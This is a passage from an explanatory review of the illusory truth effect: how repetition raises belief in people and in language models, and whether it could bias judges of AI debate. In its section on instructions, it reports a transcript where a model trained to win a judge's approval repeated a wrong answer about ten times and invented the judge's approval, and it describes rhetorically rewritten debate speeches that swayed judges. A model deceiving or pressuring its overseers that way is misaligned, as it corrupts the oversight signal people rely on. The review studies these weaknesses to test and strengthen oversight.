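When several people independently make the same claim, that is better evidence than one person repeating it. If listeners allow for this, they should believe a claim more after hearing it from three speakers than after hearing it three times from one. The fluency account predicts no difference, because the claim becomes equally easy to process either way.

Pillai and Fazio tested these predictions in two further experiments. In one, participants saw headlines that either one social media user or several had shared, always in the same words. In the other, either one user repeated a headline verbatim or several users shared different versions of it. Repetition increased belief in both experiments, and the number of users made no reliable difference. The three experiments had 718 participants in total.

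People do respond to agreement in other settings. Pillai and Fazio cite research in which people were more confident in a claim backed by several independent sources of evidence than in one backed by a single repetitive source. In other studies, learning how many climate scientists agree made people more likely to accept that humans are causing climate change. Participants in these studies could see the agreement in one place, such as a series of articles on the same topic or a single statistic.

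Someone scrolling through a news feed has a harder task, because they have to remember who shared each headline, work out that several people agreed, and then use that agreement when judging the claim. Pillai and Fazio thought people might not manage the first two steps. If so, one account repeating a claim could make it seem about as believable as several people could, if other posts come between the repetitions.

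The experiments tested only a mild form of consensus, though. The users were strangers to the participants, and all the headlines in the first experiment came from fact-checked or reputable reports. Agreement among dozens of people, or among friends and known experts, might matter more. Participants in the first experiment also rated the headlines immediately after the exposure phase, so it is unclear how the number of speakers would affect judgements weeks later.

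### Repetition within a single text

In most experiments, the repeats are scattered among unrelated statements, with no reason given for them. In a newspaper article, a speech or a debate transcript, they are close together and usually deliberate, so readers may wonder why they were included.

Hassan and Barber describe a 2013 experiment in which Thomas Koch and Thomas Zerback varied how often a claim appeared in a newspaper interview. The interview was with the founder of a system of microcredit, or small loans to poor people. The claim that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared one, three, five or seven times.

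Repetition seemed to affect readers in two opposing ways. It made the statement more believable, as in other experiments. But readers who saw the statement more often also trusted the speaker less and were more likely to think the speaker was trying to persuade them. This led to reactance, a motivation to resist pressure on one's freedom to decide, which lowered belief in the statement. *Again and again (and again)* (Koch, 2017) describes the benefit of familiarity as mostly unconscious and the resistance as a result of recognising the speaker's intent.

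The overall effect depends on which influence is larger. Suppose each extra repetition raises a truth rating by 0.10 points through familiarity and lowers it by 0.08 through suspicion. The rating then rises by 0.02 points per repetition, and an experimenter who looks only at the total might conclude that repetition barely matters.

Koch and Zerback separated the two influences with a structural equation model, which estimates several linked relationships at once. This is weaker evidence than a direct experimental test because the researchers controlled how often the statement appeared but not how suspicious each reader became. Some readers may have doubted the claim first and then decided the speaker was pushing it. In that case, the model could overstate how much suspicion reduced belief.

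Repeating a claim within a single text can increase belief in it. DiFonzo and colleagues placed rumours in a story and found that belief kept rising over as many as nine repetitions, though by smaller and smaller amounts. Hassan and Barber advise caution because these experiments used only one rumour for each number of repetitions, so the wording of particular rumours could have affected the results.

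### Slogans, posters and advertisements

Political campaigns repeat their messages openly, so they offer another test of whether people resist repetition. In *Wiederholung und Wahrheit*, Koch and Zerback showed people election slogans and varied how often one of them appeared. Repetition made the slogan more credible, but only to people who already knew something about its topic. Its credibility may also have risen at first and then fallen with further repetition.

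Repetition had more effect here on people who knew the topic, which is surprising because people who know little might be expected to rely more on familiarity. The referential theory may explain this. People who know the topic already have related ideas in memory, so a short slogan has more to connect with. To others, it may remain a vague phrase however often they see it.

The tone of a message may matter too. *Effects of message repetition and negativity on credibility judgments and political attitudes* reports an online experiment with campaign posters. When negative posters appeared often, people found them less credible and became more negative towards the political issue on the posters.

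Koch reviews a larger body of research on how repetition changes attitudes, or how favourably people view something. Results vary widely, but repeating a persuasive message most often improves attitudes at first and then worsens them. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis in which attitudes towards advertisements improved up to about ten exposures and then worsened. In another meta-analysis, liking for neutral, initially unfamiliar things rose until about 62 exposures. The earlier decline for advertisements fits the idea that people resist obvious persuasion. But someone can grow tired of an advertisement and still believe what it says, so neither figure shows when belief in a claim would begin to fall.

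In Koch's model, the number of repetitions matters less than how closely they follow one another and whether people notice them. An advertisement that runs ten times over several months may attract little attention, while ten showings in quick succession can make the intent to persuade obvious. People who notice a message may get used to it and stop thinking about it, but Koch expects them to become more alert and look for flaws when it is hard to ignore. The model was meant to reconcile earlier findings, and it includes so many influences that it can fit almost any result after the fact, so it should be tested on predictions made in advance.

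### Repeated arguments

Unlike a trivia statement, an argument gives reasons, and a reader may not understand them all the first time. Repetition could therefore change people's minds by helping them think through the reasons, as well as by making the argument familiar.

The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty proposed that repetition affects people in two stages. At first, it gives them more opportunity to consider the arguments and their implications. With too much repetition, they become bored or feel pressured, and begin to think of objections. Koch adds that people who have recognised an attempt to persuade them tend to refute weak arguments. On this view, a few repetitions should help a strong argument more than a weak one, because repeating a weak argument gives people another chance to find its flaws.

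Koch suggests that once people are used to a message, they stop engaging with its arguments and rely on superficial signs, such as how familiar it is. Repetition could then help a weak argument because nobody is examining it closely. Koch also notes that the two-stage account, which requires people to pay attention, cannot explain why they come to like things they have seen too briefly to think about. Careful thought is therefore probably not the only way repetition works.

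A speaker who makes the same point in several different ways might benefit from familiarity while arousing less suspicion. According to studies that Koch cites, people are more willing to change their attitudes if they think a message contains new information than if they think it is the same message again. In Pillai and Fazio's experiments, paraphrasing headlines made them seem truer by as much as exact repetition did, although those experiments did not involve anyone arguing a case.

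## Do language models rate repeated claims as truer?

Some, but not all, language models rate repeated claims as truer. In the most thorough test so far, repetition raised truth ratings by about one point on a seven-point scale in two small models, but by little or nothing in two others. The direct tests have all used small or older models, though related work shows how some stronger models handle repeated evidence.

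A model that shows the effect may not show it for the same reason people do. People keep at most a trace of a sentence they read earlier, and on the fluency account that trace makes the sentence easier to read again. A language model bases each piece of text it produces on its context, which includes its instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. If a claim came up earlier in the conversation, the whole sentence is still in the context when the model rates it. This process does not require a feeling of ease, so similar ratings from people and models are not evidence of a similar cause.

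### The first test

*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,000 people with 1,000 participants simulated using text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since retired. Each participant rated 32 statements in an exposure phase and 32 in a test phase, half of which were repeats from the first phase. The ratings covered truth, interest, importance and sentiment (how sad or cheerful a statement was).

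For statements with middling ratings, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.26 points on a six-point scale for people and by 0.54 for the model. It did not reliably raise or lower ratings of interest, importance or sentiment for people or the model.

Repetition also had no effect on either group's truth ratings if they had already rated the statement's truth in the exposure phase. This may reflect the benefit of focusing on accuracy, but the model could also have copied its earlier ratings because its prompt for the test phase listed them, whereas people had to rely on memory.

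Griffin and colleagues describe four possible explanations for the model's behaviour, which can overlap:

- Something in the network's internal activity may register that a statement has appeared before and make the answer "true" more likely. This could be a rough counterpart of fluency, but it need not be.
- People often use the word "true" for things they have heard before, so a model that learns words from their use may learn this as part of the meaning.
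- The model may have learned from human writing that people tend to accept repeated statements, and may reproduce that pattern.
- The model may have picked up a pattern by mistake that does not exist in its training text.

All four explanations predict higher truth ratings, so researchers can't use ratings to tell them apart. The third is especially a problem for anyone who wants to use models to study people, because a model could imitate the results of the illusory truth effect without having anything like the process that causes it.

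### Four models and a simulated news feed

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) reused the 100 statements from 2023 to test four newer models. They wanted to know whether simulated social media users have the same biases as real ones. About two thirds of the statements were false, and they ranged from obscure claims to absurd ones such as "Birds aren't real".

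The researchers told each model to act as a Twitter user and showed it five news feeds of four tweets each, one after another. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 tweets appeared once each. The model chose whether to reshare each tweet, comment on it or do nothing. With the feeds still in its context, it then rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale.

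Bouleimen and colleagues tested each statement with ten different sets of surrounding tweets and ran each set three times, which produced 336,000 ratings. The three runs gave nearly identical answers, so there are far fewer than 336,000 independent measurements. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

| Rating | Gemma-3-4b | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
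|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

The increases in Gemma and Qwen are close to the roughly 0.7 points that five earlier readings added in Hassan and Barber's first experiment, although people in that experiment rated the claims a week later and on a six-point scale.

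The ratings other than truth are there to rule out a simpler explanation. People tend to like familiar things more, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. A model might similarly give higher numbers to anything it has seen before, whatever the question. With truth ratings alone, researchers couldn't distinguish this from an illusory truth effect. If repetition affects judgements of truth in particular, truth ratings should rise more than the others.

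Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose the most. They attribute Qwen's results to mere exposure, because its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings. Llama showed a small truth effect while its other ratings fell, and GPT-5-nano showed no truth effect.

These labels oversimplify the data. Gemma's ratings of importance and sentiment also rose by well over half a point, while the people in the 2023 experiment showed no such increases. At least part of Gemma's truth effect may therefore be a general tendency to rate familiar claims higher. Qwen's truth ratings rose about twice as much as its interest ratings and more than twice as much as its sentiment ratings, so the increase was not uniform. Importance is also an imperfect comparison, because a widely repeated claim might reasonably seem more important.

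The effect depended on how true the model had first rated a statement. For Gemma, the estimated increase from repetition was about 1.6 points for a statement first rated 2 ("probably false"), but only about 0.1 for one first rated 6 ("probably true").

Features of the simulated feed other than repetition may also have affected the ratings. A model that has reshared a tweet may later rate it as true because that rating is consistent with resharing it. In one example conversation, the model reshared the repeated claim twice before rating it "possibly true". The instruction to act as a Twitter user may have led the models to answer as such a person would be expected to. Testing the models after they had only read the statements would help separate these influences from repetition.

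Ratings varied about as much with the surrounding tweets (25.3% of the variance) as with the statement itself (24.3%). Repetition, the type of rating and the choice of model together explained only 6.4%. The design can't show which features of the surrounding tweets affected the ratings.

All four models were small, and they differed in training as well as size, so the results don't show whether larger models are more resistant. The researchers also tried a small reasoning model, one that works through a problem in writing before answering, but dropped it because its answers exceeded the length limit.

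### False answers and long discussions

Repetition can also change a model's answer to a question it would otherwise get right. In *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) first found trivia questions that each model could answer. They then put a false statement, such as "Alfred Hitchcock directed 2001: A Space Odyssey", before the question and repeated the statement up to ten times. The table shows the share of correct answers.

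| Times the false statement appeared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, asked for the true answer | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 83% |
| 1 | 92% | 93% | 36% |
| 2 | 76% | 85% | 23% |
| 5 | 71% | 82% | 18% |
| 10 | 69% | 81% | 16% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 30 percentage points on questions it could answer, which is a large effect, although Bouleimen and colleagues describe the model as resilient in this experiment. Later repetitions had less effect than earlier ones, as they do with people. But these models may have treated the false statement as a sign of what the user wanted to hear, particularly when it appeared ten times in a row. Asking for the true answer reduced GPT-4o's errors by more than a third, which suggests this was part of the reason for them. All of these models are now old.

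Models can change their answers even more after a long discussion, but discussions contain arguments as well as repetition. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5 switched sides in 54.7% of cases, and in 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with facts. Claude Sonnet 4 switched in about a quarter of cases in both conditions.

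Models also changed some of their political answers after reading long texts that weren't presented as attempts to persuade them. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers. Removing up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question did not consistently reduce the changes. Geng and colleagues suggest that the general slant of a long text matters more than particular facts in it.

These results are consistent with the lack of an effect in GPT-5-nano. Geng and colleagues tested the much larger GPT-5, and their debates gave it new reasons to change its answer. A model could reasonably ignore the fifth copy of a tweet and still respond to a good argument.

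### Counting one source twice

Language models often answer questions using documents found by a search tool, and several of those documents may repeat a single original. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) reports that 18.9% of 200,000 sampled news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. Most copies came from wire services, shared ownership or syndication, so they were not independent confirmation.

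In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models handle repeated claims. They asked the models which of two conflicting tables gave the correct value for a fictional person, place or thing, so the models could not rely on facts learned in training. When one table came from a government body and the other from a social media user, the models generally chose the government's value.

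The researchers then added a second copy of the social media table in three different ways, to separate repetition from agreement between sources.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Two tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| Two tables from different users | 33.9 points |
| One table credited to two users | 6.2 points |

Repeating the table made every model favour the social media claim, even when both copies came from the same user. Crediting a single table to two users had much less effect, although it indicated as much agreement as two separate tables. The number of copies therefore mattered far more than the number of sources, much as Pillai and Fazio found with people.

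These models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, so the preference for repeated claims is not limited to the smallest ones. But the models had to choose an answer without first reasoning step by step.

More recent models can do much better, at least when the task makes clear how the reports are related. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four models a probability problem with an exact answer. Two sources each made three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how much reports from the same source depended on each other, and included all the relevant numbers in the problem.

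Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true and one source reports three times that it is. If the reports are independent, the probability rises to about 86%. If the second and third copy the first, it should rise only to 65%, because the copies add no evidence.

When one source's reports have a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports should count as 1.70 independent ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them almost exactly this weight. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.64 reports, and it counted three pure copies as 2.91 reports instead of one. GPT-6 Luna gave too little weight to the three reports correlated at 0.3, counting them together as only 0.67 of a report.

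This shows that strong models can discount copies correctly, but not that they always will. A model reading real search results isn't told how far the sources depend on each other. The two accurate models also used step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers had switched off for Haiku and Luna, so the difference may come from reasoning, general ability, or both.

### Telling a model to ignore repetition

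Telling a language model to disregard repetition is equivalent to warning people about the effect of repetition. Schuster and colleagues told their models to consider how credible each source was and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the preference for repeated claims, but in most cases not enough to restore the models' original ranking of sources. Warnings also only partly reduce the effect in people.

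Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained the small Gemma-3-4B model to give the same answer to both prompts in pairs that differed only in whether one table appeared twice. Combined with an instruction to consider the sources, this reduced the influence of repetition by up to 79.2%. The model also lost some of its original preferences, with its preference for government information over unattributed information falling from 29.6 to 21.5 points. It is unclear how well this would work outside such simple conflicts between tables.

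An instruction to ignore repetition can also make a good model less accurate. Shao and colleagues told their models to count only the first report from each source, which is right if the later reports are copies but discards useful evidence if they are independent. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction every time, and their typical error rose from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. For Haiku, the instruction reduced errors when the reports were copies and increased them by about as much when the reports were independent. People who try to discount familiarity also risk discarding useful evidence.

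### An explanation without fluency

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer an account of how models use outside claims that doesn't involve any feeling of ease. Before a model reads a claim, it already gives some probability to each possible answer. In their account, the claim has two effects: it reduces the weight of those initial probabilities, and it gives the suggested answer a boost. Let $q$ be the probabilities before the claim and $p$ those after it. For a suggested answer $v$ and an alternative $y$,

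$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \phi$$

where $w$ is the weight of the initial probabilities and $\phi$ is the boost. An ideal reasoner would have a $w$ of 1. In arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis measured values between 0.20 and 0.65.

Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 90% to the right answer and 10% to a wrong one, and someone suggests the wrong one with a boost that triples its odds. If $w$ is 1, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 25%. If $w$ is 0.4, the model underweights its initial probabilities, so the wrong answer rises to about 55% and the model will probably make the mistake. No part of this calculation depends on how easy the claim was to process.

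Kawada and Kellis tested this account in more than ten million trials with 12 models. Later messages persuaded the models less than the first did. The models were also more easily persuaded of answers they already rated as likely, including their own typical mistakes.

In a set of logic problems, some models correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it, then adopted the same answer 93% to 100% of the time when it was suggested to them. This looks like knowledge neglect, but the researchers could examine the networks directly, which nobody can do with a person's memory. In a Llama model, they found an internal signal of whether the answer was valid, but changing it barely affected the model's final choice. Changing the corresponding signal in a Gemma model did affect the final choice.

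Choosing between the explanations Griffin and colleagues proposed requires this kind of internal evidence. But Kawada and Kellis mainly studied suggested answers to problems, not truth ratings of repeated trivia, so the cause of Gemma's higher ratings in the news-feed experiment remains unknown. The differences between Llama and Gemma also make a single explanation for every model unlikely.

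## Could repetition sway the judge of an AI debate?

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides between them. The judge may read the same few claims many times within minutes, often on an unfamiliar subject, so repetition could plausibly affect the verdict. No published experiment seems to have varied only repetition in a debate. Related research suggests the effect would usually be small but could matter when one side repeats itself much more than the other.

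### Why claims recur in debates

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to check directly. Developers often train language models on human ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer an answer that sounds right to one that is right. In a debate, each system can win by exposing errors in the other's case. The judge can be a person or a weaker model, and developers can use the verdicts as a training signal. The proposal relies on the idea that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

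Debaters restate their own claims to keep them in the judge's mind and their opponent's claims to answer them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used three-round debates with up to 100 words per turn. In one, a debater had to argue that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, had produced a record 59 megajoules, while the other had to argue that the experiment had never sustained a fusion reaction. If the first debater mentions the record in every turn and the second disputes it in the last two, the judge reads the claim five times. The judge also sees it in the question before the debate and again when giving a verdict, for a total of seven times.

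The rules of a debate can add to the repetition. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues did not allow new evidence in the final speeches, so debaters had to go back over evidence the judge had already read.

### How a debate differs from a trivia experiment

A judge usually decides right after reading the debate, when repetition tends to have its largest effect. But judges also know from the start that they must decide what is true, and focusing on accuracy usually weakens the effect, at least for a while. Carro and colleagues' judges even chose between the two statements before reading the debate. This protection may not extend to the supporting claims, because a judge can weigh the two answers without assessing every claim.

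Judges also know that each debater would defend its answer whether or not it was true. An ideal reasoner would ignore repetition from such a source, but the experiments with liars and with advice suggest that people don't ignore it completely. But a transcript names the speaker beside each claim, so judges don't have to remember who made it. Knowing that the source is partisan should therefore weaken the effect without removing it. Heavy repetition may weaken it further by making the judge suspicious, as in the newspaper interview about microcredit.

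Debaters also give reasons, which trivia statements lack. Reasons give the judge a better basis for deciding than familiarity, so they should weaken the effect. But repetition can help a judge follow a difficult argument, so even if repeated arguments won more often, that would not be enough to show a bias.

An immediate rebuttal should also weaken the effect, since the judge decides while the rebuttal is still fresh. But the rebuttal comes from an opponent who would have objected whether or not the claim was true, so it may work less like a fact-checker's explanation than like Facebook's "Disputed" tag, which did little to reduce the effect of repetition.

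Repetition is most likely to matter when the judge knows little about the question. Before the debate, Carro and colleagues' human judges chose the right statement only 48.5% of the time on average, so many were probably guessing. As with trivia, a small boost in how true a claim seems changes the most answers when people are undecided. If repetition helps only one side and judges' impressions follow a bell curve, a boost of 0.10 standard deviations would raise the chance of an undecided judge choosing that side from 50% to 54%. The meta-analysis average of 0.37 would raise it to 64%. The smaller boost is probably more realistic for a debate, because judges are trying to find the truth as they read and they see both sides.

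### When repetition by both sides cancels out

An obvious reply is that both debaters can repeat themselves, so neither gains an advantage. This would be true if the judge read both sides' main claims equally often and each repetition helped equally. The logarithmic curve from Hassan and Barber's first experiment gives a rough idea of what happens otherwise. If the judge meets one side's claim $n_A$ times and the other's $n_B$ times, counting the final judgement, the first side's advantage in truth ratings is about

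$$0.24 \times \log_2\left(\frac{n_A}{n_B}\right)$$

points on a six-point scale. The advantage is zero when the numbers are equal. It is 0.24 points when one claim appears eight times and the other four, the same as for two against one. A debater who restates a claim in order to rebut it also adds to the opponent's count. Two such restatements could take a claim from four encounters to six, which is worth about 0.14 points. These figures come from people who rated trivia a week later, so the advantage in a real debate could be quite different.

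The balance fails if one debater writes more than the other, or if they use their words differently. A debater with little evidence has more room to repeat itself than one with a lot of evidence to present. If both spend half their words on repetition, any gain from familiarity may cancel out, but the judge sees less evidence. That probably hurts the side with more to present, which will often be the side that is right. Training could make this worse, because both systems will learn to repeat themselves if repetition wins debates.

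Researchers often use consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, as a baseline for debate. No opponent replies, so nothing offsets any effect that the system's repetition has on the judge.

### What the debate experiments show

Carro and colleagues tested debate and consultancy with 507 non-expert judges, using Claude Opus 4.5 as both the debaters and the consultant. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. In the basic debate condition, the share of judges who chose the right statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

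The people in the debate condition had started below 50%, so part of their gain may be a return to chance. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, who would get at least 57.6% right about one time in eleven if they tossed coins. The result looks stronger when the researchers include people who read a debate before discussing it with others, because 61.3% of that larger group chose the right statement.

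Language models gained less. The table shows the accuracy of people and of models that judged debates without an assigned belief about the topic.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
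| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Susceptibility to repetition may not be why Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell to about chance. It is one of the two models whose truth ratings rose by about a point with repetition in the news-feed experiment, but it may have been too small to follow arguments written by a much stronger model. Accuracy also fell somewhat for Llama-3.1-8B, which had barely reacted to repetition in the news feed.

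None of these figures measures the effect of repetition, because Carro and colleagues did not vary how often claims appeared. Accuracy is also a poor measure of that effect, because the consultant argued for the right statement in some sessions and the wrong one in others. If the sessions were evenly split and repetition had persuaded every judge, accuracy would have been 50%, close to what the researchers found. People became more confident after consultancy without becoming more accurate. Repetition could cause this, but so could any one-sided argument, even without repetition.

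Panels of judges can add their own repetition. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge in the minority read points for the opposing answer from both of the others. Minority judges changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for majority judges. They may have been responding to the number of judges who disagreed with them, the repeated points or the reasons given, and the design can't separate these effects.

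*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) came closer to testing repetition, because it compared debates with and without the later speeches. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model then judged whether it was correct. The researchers used 976 programming problems, 120 puzzles and five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. They scored the judges using macro-F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

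Debate beat consultancy by 0.140, 0.140 and 0.157 in three of the five pairings. In the other two, the differences were 0.014 and −0.002, which could be due to chance. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them.

The later speeches made almost no difference to the judge's verdicts. In one of the successful pairings, the judge scored 0.846 after reading only the answer and the critic's opening, and 0.833 after reading the full debate. Across all three successful pairings, the short and full versions led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Debaters do most of their restating in later speeches, so this is some evidence, though not strong, against a large effect of repetition on models that can check an answer for themselves. Later speeches also contain new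 arguments, and repetition by the two sides may have cancelled out. In consultancy, where it could not cancel out, the extra speeches made judges more likely to accept the proposed answer whether it was right or wrong. Either repetition or ordinary persuasion could explain this.

Other results on longer debates are mixed. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that additional rounds helped in consultancy but not in debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model to argue about mathematics problems before a weaker judge model. An extra rebuttal helped when they deliberately weakened the judge further, but not with the standard judge. Longer debates therefore don't seem to harm verdicts in general, but each extra speech mixes repetition with new information.

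Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence that presentation can sway human judges even when an opponent replies. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty, with the chance of a bonus for a correct verdict. In most debates, a language model had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, using misleading emphasis on early information (anchoring), logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

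Extra length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but it was not statistically significant. The longer speeches also added a supporting reason, so this was not a test of repetition. Ordinary rhetoric may have less influence, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction.

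People who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the rhetoric may have led them to discount it, just as suspicious people seem to discount repeated messages. But people who already disagreed with a speaker may also have been more likely to notice the speaker's tricks.

### Instructions and word limits

Some researchers use instructions to try to prevent such influences. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to "Ignore persuasive language". Carro and colleagues told debaters not to end a turn with an "In summary" paragraph, because more rounds would follow. This should reduce repetition, although the same prompt asked debaters to use "persuasive rhetoric". Neither team reports comparing results with and without these instructions, so their effect is unknown.

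One of Kenton and colleagues' transcripts suggests that telling a judge to ignore persuasion is not a reliable safeguard. In this version of the training, there was no critic, and the model earned rewards by convincing the judge. Late in training, the model gave the wrong answer, 128, to a counting problem. It stated that number at least ten times, insisted it was correct, and made up approval from the judge. The real judge accepted the answer. A single transcript can't show what convinced the judge, but it does show that training a model to win a judge's approval can produce highly repetitive text.

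Elasky and colleagues measured the effect of related instructions. Their original prompt included four passages that, among other things, told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example independently. Removing all four raised the judge's score from 0.692 to 0.774 in consultancy, where it saw only one side, but barely changed its score in debate (0.833 to 0.847). The instructions had apparently made the judge reject too many correct answers in consultancy. A stronger judge was much less sensitive to them. Warnings about repetition could cause similar overcorrection, so researchers should check whether they improve verdicts as well as whether they increase scepticism.

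Word limits are a more direct way to restrict repetition. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that model judges favour longer arguments, even when they are worse. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics without a word limit wrote longer and longer speeches and soon won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. But a tight limit leaves less room to explain a subtle error. These experiments also did not separate repetition from other padding.

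### Can models detect repeated claims?

Software that finds repeated claims could warn the judge or remove the duplicates. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested whether six leading models could find nine features of news writing that may bias readers, including repeated claims. An article had to assert the same claim at least twice, in the same or different words; returning to the same subject wasn't enough. Two trained annotators labelled 50 English articles, and a third reviewed their labels. They found repeated claims in 45.

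When asked which articles contained repeated claims, the models scored lower than a program that answered "yes" every time would have. After seeing ten annotated examples, they had an average F1 score of 0.89. This measure combines the share of flagged articles that did contain repeated claims with the share of articles containing them that the model found. The program would have scored about 0.95 because repetition was so common.

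The models did much worse when they had to mark the repeated passages and group those that made the same claim, scoring 0.30 on average. Across all nine features, the best model scored 0.22 on this task, compared with 0.50 when Fettach and De Bie scored one annotator against the other. The models had only a one-line definition of each feature, while the annotators had a detailed guide. The researchers also didn't ask the models to reason step by step, so the results may understate what models can do.

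Debate transcripts may be easier to analyse because they are often shorter than news articles and identify each speaker. But debaters have to restate some claims to answer them, and a useful detector would need to distinguish these restatements from padding. The labels in BAIT would not be enough to train such a detector, because they mark passages that annotators thought likely to influence readers, and nobody measured whether those passages did influence readers.

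### A fair test of repetition

A fair test would use debates on questions with known answers and change only how often a debater states its main claim. In one version, the debater would state the claim four times. In the other, it would state the claim once and instead repeat a fact that both sides accept and that is irrelevant to the answer, such as the location of the fusion experiment. Both versions would then have the same arguments, word count and amount of repetition. Independent readers could list the arguments in each version to confirm that they match.

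Repeating an irrelevant fact might make a debater look foolish, so another version should fill the space with varied background information. Researchers should also avoid choosing debates based on whether repetition sways a model, since this could exaggerate the effect.

In some debates only the correct side would repeat its claim, in others only the wrong side, and in the rest both or neither. Comparing the debates where both sides repeat with those where neither does would show whether the effects of repetition cancel out. Judges would give their verdict immediately, then rate the truth of each side's main claim and say whether either debater had seemed too insistent. Half the debates could use paraphrases, which are closer to how debaters normally repeat themselves.

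If repetition moved verdicts by four percentage points towards the side that used it, the experiment would need about 1,200 people across the two one-sided conditions, each judging one debate, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Testing model judges would be much cheaper, and researchers could run every debate twice, reversing the speaking order the second time.

The results could also help explain any effect. If repetition works by making claims familiar, it should help the right and wrong sides about equally, but if it mainly helps judges follow an argument, it should help the side with the better argument more.
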